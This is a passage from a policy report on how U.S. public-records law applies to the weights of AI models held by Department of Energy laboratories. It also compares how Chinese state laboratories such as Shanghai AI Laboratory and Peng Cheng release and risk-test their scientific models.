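The Sandia case is closer to laboratory custody. John Gilmore requested CLERVER in December 1993 and planned to put it on the internet. DOE had let Sandia's operator claim copyright five months earlier. The U.S. District Court, N.D. California ruled against Gilmore for several independent reasons:

- DOE had only a limited license, so it didn't control the software.
- Sandia's operator was not itself an agency, because DOE didn't supervise its daily work.
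- The software revealed nothing about how DOE operated.
- Even if CLERVER were an agency record, the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information would protect it.

The ruling helps laboratories less than it seems to. It comes from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. The reasoning about control depends on the operator's copyright, which might not exist for weights. It would also weaken once DOE gained the right to distribute a program publicly. And the court accepted that records owned by the government under a contract are agency records even if the contractor keeps them. Gilmore might have done better if DOE hadn't given up the copyright, although he would still have faced the exemption.

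Courts have ruled both ways in other cases about contractors. The ruling that most helps a requester came in 2008, when a judge found that the medical files of chimpanzees at a contractor-run facility were agency records. The National Institutes of Health owned the files, the animals and the building, and DOE similarly owns Argonne's site. But in 2018 the appeals court that covers New Mexico held that a contractor's documents did not become agency records just because the agency could have asked for them.

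A requester has some choice among these courts. FOIA allows a lawsuit in Washington, in the district where the requester lives or works, or in the district where the records are. Someone who wanted a Los Alamos model would probably sue in Washington rather than New Mexico.

### Grounds for refusal

DOE can still refuse to release an agency record if an exemption covers it. Three of the nine matter most for weights.

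Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Judges rarely overrule officials on what would harm national security, so the exemption is a strong defense for withholding any model that contains secrets and is kept on a classified network.

Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret, such as Restricted Data about nuclear weapons. It can also cover joint research with companies. A 1989 law lets a laboratory and a company sign a cooperative research and development agreement. The government may then withhold results for up to five years if they would have been trade secrets or confidential business information had the company supplied them. Five years is probably longer than most models will stay at the frontier. The order that launched the Genesis Mission, published in the Federal Register, names these agreements as one way for DOE to work with outside partners,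 so many of the mission's models could qualify.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtained from a person. A "person" here can be a company or university but not a federal agency. Courts used to require evidence that release would seriously hurt the owner's business or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

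The change makes it much easier to protect a company's weights because officials now need to show less. Under the old rule, withholding Livermore's intrusion detector was hard to defend because the local office hadn't explained how publication would hurt the University of California. But a 2016 amendment still requires agencies to identify a foreseeable harm before they withhold most exempt records.

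A laboratory's own work can qualify as commercial too. In 2000, Sandia sold a company a license to a manufacturing manual and associated software for $470,000, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Licensing of Trade Secrets by Sandia National Laboratories*. But a laboratory that had promised never to sell a hazardous model would have trouble describing it as a commercial asset.

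### Rules that favor sharing

The SHARE IT Act, which President Biden signed in December 2024, requires federal agencies to share custom software with one another so that taxpayers don't pay for the same program twice. It gives the public no right to the code, and it exempts classified code and national security systems. It also covers only source code, and model weights are not source code in any ordinary sense.

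The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) goes further. It requires agencies to share their custom AI code, including "models and model weights", with the rest of the government. Agencies must also publish AI code as open source where practicable, but it is unclear whether this requirement covers weights.

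The memo is unlikely to force the release of a dangerous model. Agencies may refuse to share code if a law or contract forbids it, or if sharing would create an identifiable risk to national security or public safety. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, or to most AI used for basic or applied research. Its definition of an agency leaves out government-owned laboratories that contractors run. The memo might still cover their models, because it applies to AI developed on an agency's behalf, and DOE is an agency. But the memo gives the public no rights, so an outsider couldn't sue to enforce it.

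The policy still seems to be in force. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to keep following it, along with a 2016 policy on open-source code. But a presidential directive in June 2026 told national security agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An official who had to choose between the two instructions for a hazardous model would almost certainly guard it.

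### Three requests

Suppose someone files requests for the weights of three models. Federal employees at the National Energy Technology Laboratory trained the first, Argonne's contractor trained the second, and the third is OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos.

| | Federal employees' model | Argonne's model | o3 at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could claim US copyright? | Nobody | The contractor, if DOE agrees and weights qualify | OpenAI, if weights qualify |
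| Is it an agency record? | Probably | Could go either way | Probably not |
| Best ground for refusal | Classification, or a joint-research agreement | Confidential business information, or a joint-research agreement | Confidential business information |
| Chance of release | Good if the model is harmless, poor if DOE classifies it | Low | Close to zero |

The model built by federal employees is the most exposed to disclosure. DOE created it, controls it and uses it, and Exemption 4 wouldn't apply because the department didn't obtain it from anyone else. If the model predicts how pipes corrode and no company took part in the research, DOE would have few good reasons to refuse. It could argue, as in the medical tapes case, that the weights don't reveal how the government works. That argument might succeed in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings are binding, but it would be a weak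 basis for withholding a dangerous model.

The request to Argonne is the hardest to predict. If the University of Chicago's company has no copyright in the weights and its contract makes them government property, they look like an agency record. DOE's regulation, as quoted by the U.S. District Court, N.D. California, commits the department to releasing such records even when the contractor holds them. But if the contractor certifies that release would hurt the data's commercial value, DOE releases the data only if the government itself possesses it.

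It is unclear who possesses a file on a government-owned supercomputer that a contractor operates. In Gilmore's case, both sides agreed that Sandia's operator had the software, so the judge didn't have to decide. If an official at DOE headquarters downloaded the weights, the government would clearly have a copy. Argonne could still rely on Exemption 4, which is the main reason release is unlikely.

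DOE has by far the strongest case for withholding o3. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights, and the armed guards who accompanied them are good evidence that both sides expected them to stay private. A court has ruled that a legal database the Justice Department licensed from a publisher was not an agency record, because the license restricted what the department could do with it. The copy at Los Alamos is also on a classified system. A requester would have to overcome all these obstacles.

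The requester would probably do better to ask for documents about the model. Contracts, access rules, test results and incident reports show how an agency makes decisions, which is what Congress wanted FOIA to reveal. DOE might black out parts of them, but it would find it harder to withhold them completely. The requester can't make DOE put new questions to the model, because the act covers only records that already exist, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains in *Records Subject to FOIA*.

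Stored answers already exist, which could be a problem for a custodian that keeps detailed logs. Someone could request a million of them and use them to train an imitation of the model. DOE could probably withhold many of the answers because they would contain scientists' unpublished ideas, but it might have to review them in batches and release the harmless parts.

### Dangerous but not classified

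The most awkward case is a model that federal employees train only on public chemistry papers but that turns out to be very good at designing nerve agents. It contains no Restricted Data or company secrets, and FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information.

The government used to avoid such disclosures with Exemption 2, which covers agencies' internal personnel rules. The Department of Energy suggested in 1997 that the exemption might protect Livermore's intrusion detector, because people could use the program to evade the law. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), after a Puget Sound resident requested maps showing how far an explosion at a naval depot might reach. The Navy argued that the maps would help an attacker, but the court held that Exemption 2 didn't cover them. It noted that the government could classify sensitive information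 or ask Congress for a specific law.

DOE has another option, which it used after a court ordered it to release records about a reactor in Idaho. It labeled parts of the records Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, a category that the Atomic Energy Act protects from disclosure. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Controls on Unclassified Info Invoked to Evade FOIA*, DOE admitted that it had not treated the documents that way before. The category covers sensitive nuclear information, so it wouldn't protect information about nerve agents.

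DOE would therefore probably classify the chemistry model. Senior officials can do this even after a request arrives, if the information meets the usual standards and hasn't already been released to the public. A government-owned model that can design chemical weapons would very likely qualify. But classification would disrupt the screened remote service that most civilian scientists would need. The chemist with 500 candidate drugs has no clearance, so DOE would have to explain why she could query a classified model and keep the results.

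FOIA is open to "any person", American or not. The text published by TRAC, a research group that collects government records, bars only intelligence agencies from answering requests by foreign governments. A Chinese citizen whom Congress has barred from Los Alamos can still request records from DOE, and the department would have to judge the request by what the records contain, regardless of who asked.

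The slow process gives a custodian some protection. DOE took nearly six months to refuse Gilmore's request, although the law then allowed ten working days, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled more than four years after he had asked. A model's most dangerous months would probably be over before a judge ordered its release. But an agency that relied on delay would be breaking the law that set the deadline, and the court let Gilmore keep suing over DOE's habit of answering late.

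Congress could remove the uncertainty with a narrow law exempting the weights of models that exceed a defined danger threshold. Since 2009, any new secrecy law has had to cite Exemption 3 explicitly to override FOIA. The exemption should leave test results, access rules and incident reports open to requests, because outsiders need them to judge the custodian. The law should also make DOE review each exemption regularly, so that a model doesn't stay secret after equally capable ones are free to download. DOE still couldn't use the law to refuse requests from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* notes that agencies may not use FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from Congress, although they can sometimes rely on other legal grounds, such as executive privilege.

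## What do China's state laboratories do with their models?

Chinese state-backed laboratories have put the weights of several large scientific models online. In February 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory released a trillion-parameter science model that anyone may download, alter and sell. If an equally capable model is free to download from China, guarding one at Argonne does little to keep others from getting that capability.

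### Laboratories founded by cities and provinces

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the part of China's system that most resembles DOE's. It is a national body that answers to the central government and has more than 100 research institutes. Peng Cheng Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab and Shanghai AI Laboratory are much younger, and local governments took the lead in setting them up. The term for such laboratories in Chinese policy is "new-type research institutions".

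China's science ministry issued the main national policy, *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions*, in 2019, and CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, translated it. Under the policy, a new-style institution is an independent legal body that has several kinds of investor, uses market-style management and is free to hire as it likes. It can register as a public institution, a private nonprofit or a company. Its founders are responsible for it and may dissolve it.

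The idea of the "new R&D institute" came from Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen. According to *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes* (Conlé, 2024), Shenzhen's government and Tsinghua University created what is widely considered the first one in 1995, because the city had plenty of factories but few scientists. By June 2023 the province recognized 277. Typically a local government founds an institute with a university, a company or a team of entrepreneurs. Guangdong expects its institutes to do research, turn the results into products, nurture new companies and attract talent. The local government steers them mostly by offering laboratories, incubators and other resources that serve its own plans.

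| | DOE laboratory | New-type institution |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | The federal government | Usually a city or province, with a university or company |
| Who runs it | A contractor, in 16 of 17 cases | Its own managers, under the body that founded it |
| Money | Mostly DOE's yearly appropriations | A mix of public support and other income, with no guaranteed state funding in Guangdong |
| Main purpose | Basic science, energy and nuclear weapons | Research that industry can use |

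CSET's description of these institutions as "not state-run" is misleading for a laboratory that two governments founded, though it may fit a research center inside an appliance maker. CSET adds in its notes that a large private institution will almost certainly have Communist Party members on its staff who answer to Party superiors.

The two systems have more in common than the table suggests, since both let governments hire scientists outside the civil service. The difference that matters for custody is their purpose, because a new-type institution that withheld a useful model would be failing at part of its job.

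### Peng Cheng Laboratory

The governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen founded Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. The laboratory is best known for its Cloud Brain computers. The second, built with Huawei, started at 100 quadrillion AI calculations a second, and the partners planned to raise that tenfold within a year, according to Shine's *Huawei, PCL build Cloud Brain II, a new era in AI*.

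Huawei and the search company Baidu have used the Cloud Brain to train language models. More recently, Peng Cheng Laboratory has used it to run other organizations' models, including R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on Chinese chips. Argonne's AI service plays a roughly similar role for American models.

It has also led the training of its own large models, but it has been slower than its Shanghai counterpart to release them publicly. In 2021, a team led by the laboratory trained PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with 200 billion weights, on 2,048 Huawei processors. The team wrote in *PanGu-α* (2021) that it was still looking for a proper way to give companies and research institutes access. *Psy-LLM* (2023), a paper about using such models in mental health services, noted that the largest version of PanGu-α was still not open source.

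The successor came in two sizes, with 7 billion and 201 billion weights. In *PengCheng.Mind*, Peng Cheng Laboratory calls the model open source but tells people who want to try it to apply. Running the larger version takes 16 of Huawei's Ascend processors, and adapting it takes 144. The laboratory says it is not responsible if anyone misleads, abuses or improperly spreads the model.

The application form looks a little like custody, but the laboratory gives no sign that it was worried about danger. It said it hoped the larger model would become a "seed application" for China's shared computing network and draw more people to Chinese chips and software. It has since released a small model much more openly. In 2025, Peng Cheng and Tsinghua University published the weights, code and training data of a 2-billion-parameter model, as their paper *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B* (2025) explains. The Apache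 2.0 license lets people use, change and sell the model.

### Zhejiang Lab

Zhejiang province set up Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in 2017 with Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba. The lab has a general foundation model for science, but its specialized models are more useful for thinking about custody.

Genos is a model of the human genome that Zhejiang Lab built with BGI Research, part of the Chinese genetics group BGI. More than 98% of the genome does not code for proteins, and scientists understand that part poorly. Genos processes very long stretches of DNA to predict what they do. According to the Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang Lab, BGI launch Genos-10B to decode genome's 'dark matter'*, the developers released versions with 1.2 billion and 10 billion weights, and the smaller one can run on a personal computer. They report nearly expert accuracy in tests that include diagnosing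 rare diseases.

Openly releasing a model that interprets human DNA is fairly easy to justify because its most obvious use is medical, but releasing one equally good at designing viruses would be much harder to justify. American officials worry more about BGI's data than its models. In 2023 the Commerce Department restricted exports to BGI Research, citing a risk that its genetic analysis would contribute to government surveillance.

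GeoGPT, the laboratory's assistant for earth scientists, builds on open models from Alibaba and Meta. In 2024 some geologists objected that it might reproduce Chinese censorship and that outsiders didn't know enough about its training data. The project has a governance committee that includes scientists from outside China. Such a committee can press for the better answers and clearer documentation that the critics wanted. It could do much less about a dangerous model, because it couldn't supervise copies that people had already downloaded.

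### Shanghai's trillion weights

Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro on February 4, 2026. The model has 512 "experts" but uses only eight at each step, so about 22 billion of its trillion weights are active at once, according to Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). This reduces the computation needed for each answer, but the computer still has to hold the whole model in memory.

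The model also has an Apache 2.0 license. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open such releases really are, confirms in its entry *Intern-S1* that the weights are available but found no information about the sources of the training data. Outsiders can therefore run the model but can't check whether its developers left, say, the literature on nerve agents out of the training data.

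*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares the laboratory's model with four others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Intern-S1-Pro came first on six of nine scientific tests. It scored 72.8 against Gemini's 64.9 on a test of materials, 74.8 against 58.3 on one that involves predicting properties of small molecules and the products of reactions, and 52.5 against 12.0 on one about biological sequences.

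The last result is less impressive than it looks, because the laboratory trained Intern-S1-Pro on data that the test's makers had prepared for teaching models the same tasks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini may not have had such training. A fairer comparison is with a specialist model that was trained on the same underlying data and averaged 39.2. Intern-S1-Pro beat it on 17 of 21 tasks but did much worse on a few, such as sorting RNA into families.

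The American models were ahead of Intern-S1-Pro in mathematics and programming. GPT-5.2 scored 100 on a mathematics competition and 87.7 on a coding test, while Intern-S1-Pro scored 93.1 and 74.3. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also scored higher, with 96.1 and 85.0. The Shanghai model was a very good specialist, but a company's model might still have done better on a chemistry problem that needed a lot of original reasoning.

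At one byte per weight, Intern-S1-Pro would fill about 1,000 gigabytes, or the fast memory of at least 11 of the processors in Venado. Many universities could run it, but few individuals could. The laboratory then released a model with 35 billion weights, which would easily fit on one of those processors. According to *Intern-S2-Preview*, from the laboratory's model-building project, InternLM, the smaller model performs about as well as Intern-S1-Pro on several core scientific tasks. A custodian therefore shouldn't count on dangerous models staying too big for most people to run.

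### The academy's ScienceOne 100

The Chinese Academy of Sciences has emphasized using its models within its own institutes. On April 28, 2026, it launched ScienceOne 100, which combines a general science model with eight specialized models for fields such as physics, biology and aerospace. Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Unveils AI Model System for Scientific Research* (2026) reports that more than 50 of the academy's institutes were using the system and that it came with over 2,000 research tools.

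Li (2026), in *Novel AI model to advance research and redefine innovation landscape*, reports performance figures from the academy's developers. They say the system's most popular part, an assistant for reading scientific papers, is about 90% accurate, compared with about 70% for leading international systems. They also say that letting scientists correct the system as it works cuts research time by more than 60%. The article doesn't explain how they measured either figure.

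Zeng Dajun, a researcher at the academy, told Li that the system promotes "open sharing of data, models and algorithms". The launch coverage gives no sizes or license terms, so it is unclear how much of the new version outsiders can download. As described at the launch, ScienceOne 100 looks more like the Genesis Mission's Platform than Shanghai's releases.

| Model | Number of weights | What outsiders can get | Reported performance |
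|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (Peng Cheng) | Up to 200 billion | Smaller versions | Top of a ranking for Chinese language understanding |
| Genos (Zhejiang Lab and BGI) | 1.2 billion and 10 billion | Both versions | Nearly expert at diagnosing rare diseases |
| Intern-S1-Pro (Shanghai) | 1 trillion | Weights, under Apache 2.0 | First on six of nine scientific tests |
| Intern-S2-Preview (Shanghai) | 35 billion | Weights | Close to Intern-S1-Pro on several scientific tasks |
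| ScienceOne 100 (the academy) | Not announced at launch | Unclear | 90% accuracy for its literature assistant |

Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the weights of the models it trains, which means giving up all four custody jobs. DOE does the same with its own open models and plans to do so with Genesis-Science-1, so the practice is not unique to China's state laboratories. The American models that would need guarding belong to companies, and DOE has never had to decide whether to publish such a model.

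### Why publish the weights?

Shanghai AI Laboratory says it wants to help scientists everywhere. *Towards AI4S 2.0*, its announcement of Intern-S1-Pro, describes lowering "the global research threshold" and working with universities and industry. If scientists around the world use a laboratory's model, the laboratory also gains influence over file formats, software and technical standards. Peng Cheng already helps set standards, and its researchers have written hundreds of AI papers with colleagues in Europe.

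American limits on chip exports provide a second motive for publishing weights. China doesn't have as much advanced computing power as it wants, and DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan, describes a push to get more out of the hardware it already has. When a laboratory publishes its weights, users run the model on their own chips, and others don't have to use scarce computing time to train a similar model from scratch. Every developer who adapts software to run on Huawei's processors also makes them a better substitute for Nvidia's.

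The shortage is relative, though. In April 2026 a cluster of 60,000 AI processors meant for science opened in Zhengzhou, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). With that capacity, China could probably serve a closed science model to many of its researchers if it preferred to.

Domestic adoption is the most convincing explanation for releasing the weights for free. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, says Chinese policy aims both to achieve breakthroughs at the frontier and to spread AI through the economy, and that these goals reinforce each other. The government's August 2025 plan set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Free weights are a quick way to get a model into thousands of factories, hospitals and universities, and the new-type institutions exist to spread technology.

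*Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy* (Goodrich, 2026) describes a program that scientists started and ministries later took over and subsidized. Officials will watch whether AI tools advance national goals, and they could intervene if AI greatly disrupted scientists' jobs. Because the government subsidizes this work, the laboratories' openness probably depends on officials continuing to find it useful. Jamestown describes the purpose of the frontier breakthroughs as "sovereign control", and a government that wanted control might stop its laboratories from publishing a model that would give it a military advantage.

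### Military ties

A laboratory that publishes a model isn't necessarily a civilian institution. On January 6, 2025, the US Commerce Department added Peng Cheng Laboratory to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. American companies now need a license to send the laboratory anything that export rules cover, and the department's default is to refuse. DOE has a seat on the committee that makes these decisions.

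The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) gives the same reasons for listing seven Chinese organizations, including a maker of optical instruments, an optics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Peng Cheng Laboratory. The Bureau accuses them of acquiring American goods to support China's military modernization. It also mentions hypersonic weapons, software for modeling weapons damage, and support for "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The notice doesn't specify which activities were Peng Cheng's, so it is weak evidence that the laboratory worked on hypersonic weapons.

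According to MERICS, Peng Cheng hosts one of China's most sophisticated cyber ranges, a simulated network on which people practice attack and defense. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's internet censorship system, was behind it and has called for using AI to make cyberattacks stealthier and more effective. MERICS says the Chinese military is believed to rehearse attacks there, but its short profile doesn't give a source. It also counts about 410 scientists at the laboratory in fields the government considers strategic, and infers that they are likely to help military programs. That inference is loose because a strategic field can include a lot of ordinary research.

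The academy's near-space model also has possible military uses. It simulates the air between 20 and 100 kilometers up, above most aircraft and below satellites. Its developers mention uses in navigation, remote sensing and detection, which could serve weather forecasters or an air force.

Military ties are not unusual by DOE's standards, since three of its laboratories openly design nuclear weapons. Peng Cheng has such ties and still gives some models away. Outsiders see only the models a Chinese laboratory chooses to publish, so public releases are a poor guide to what the military has.

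The Entity List restricts only what Peng Cheng can buy, so it doesn't stop the laboratory from publishing model weights or Americans from downloading them.

### What do the laboratories test?

Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more public work on dangerous abilities than the other three bodies. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing. The framework sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models are safe enough for routine release. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled release. For red-zone models, the developer should suspend release, development or both.

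The laboratory then applied the framework to leading models. Concordia AI ran the biology and chemistry tests, according to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model reached the red zone, but the testers could not rule out that most of the models were already in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), came out in February, the month the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro. It covers five kinds of risk and adds 17 difficult scenarios for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It also adds a method for teaching AI to repair security holes by setting an attacking team against a defending team.

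These are serious tests, and they are harder to reconcile with open release than with custody. A company that discovers a yellow-zone ability in a model on its own servers can add filters or limit access, but a laboratory can do neither once it has published the weights, so "controlled release" has to mean deciding before publication. The paper on Intern-S1-Pro reports scores on more than 20 benchmarks, none of which measures whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The laboratory may have tested for that separately, but users would want to see the results before deciding whether to trust the release.

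Other Chinese researchers are working on the problem. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests for frontier risks. Several of the researchers work at the academy's Institute of Automation, where Zeng also works, so the academy has people who test for danger close to people who build models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains guidance specifically for models with downloadable weights. Its authors work at Concordia AI and Z.AI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University.

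No Chinese state laboratory is widely known to have announced that it withheld a scientific model because the model was too dangerous. Peng Cheng held back the largest PanGu-α, but apparently for practical reasons. Nobody, therefore, has yet had to act on the Shanghai framework's red-zone commitment.

### What does this mean for American custody?

The chemist with 500 candidate drugs could download Shanghai's smaller model, run it on a single large processor and ask it about every compound on her list. Nobody would vet her or hold back the 12 most dangerous results. A Chinese postdoc whom Congress bars from Los Alamos or a poisoner could do the same. If the downloaded model were as good as the one at the laboratory, the laboratory's screening, logging and review would inconvenience people who obeyed the rules without stopping anyone else.

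It also would not help much if only the state laboratories stopped publishing weights, because Chinese companies release them too. Shanghai's smaller model is a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. An agreement that covered only governments' own laboratories would not stop companies from releasing theirs.

Supporters of custody can reply that the most capable models are still closed. Intern-S1-Pro trailed the leading American models in general reasoning when it came out, and the American companies have since released stronger ones. Their unreleased models found weaknesses in the cryptography protecting the internet, and no Chinese state laboratory has publicly matched that. A model trained on secret weapons data would also have no downloadable equivalent, even if open models became very good at ordinary chemistry.

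This reply is right for now, but it makes the value of custody depend on timing. Suppose open models take nine months (an invented figure) to match a closed American one. If the handover were as slow as o3's, which took about seven months, the laboratory would guard the model for only two months before the public could download something similar. The company would still be the custodian for most of those nine months, so its security would matter more than the laboratory's.

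The lag may also differ between fields. Shanghai's results suggest that open models can catch up quickly on narrow scientific tasks with good training data, and more slowly on problems that need long reasoning. A custodian should therefore compare its model with the best open one in each field. It might find that it can release the model's answers about alloys immediately but has good reason to restrict its answers about pathogens for another year.

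One of Shanghai's designs could make that kind of division easier. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August paper on a larger version with 397 billion weights, describes an add-on called Memory Decoder. The developers leave the main model unchanged and train a second, much smaller model on one field. Both models read the same question, and each assigns a probability to every possible next word. A small program called a router then picks a number λ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

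final probability = (1 − λ) × main model's probability + λ × add-on's probability

If the main model gives a word a 20% chance, the add-on gives it an 80% chance, and λ is 0.5, the combined chance is 50%. The router learns to raise λ for questions in the add-on's field and lower it for others. With a biology add-on, the average score on the biological sequence test rose from 56.9 to 60.3.

The laboratory designed this system of add-ons to provide expertise efficiently, but a custodian could also use it for security. It could publish the main model, restrict only the add-ons trained on hazardous or secret data, and attach each of those only for authorized users. This would partly solve the problem of enforcing need-to-know within a single set of weights. It would work only if the main model was harmless without its add-ons, which the custodian would have to test before publishing it. Once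 the main model was public, someone else could still train a dangerous add-on for it.
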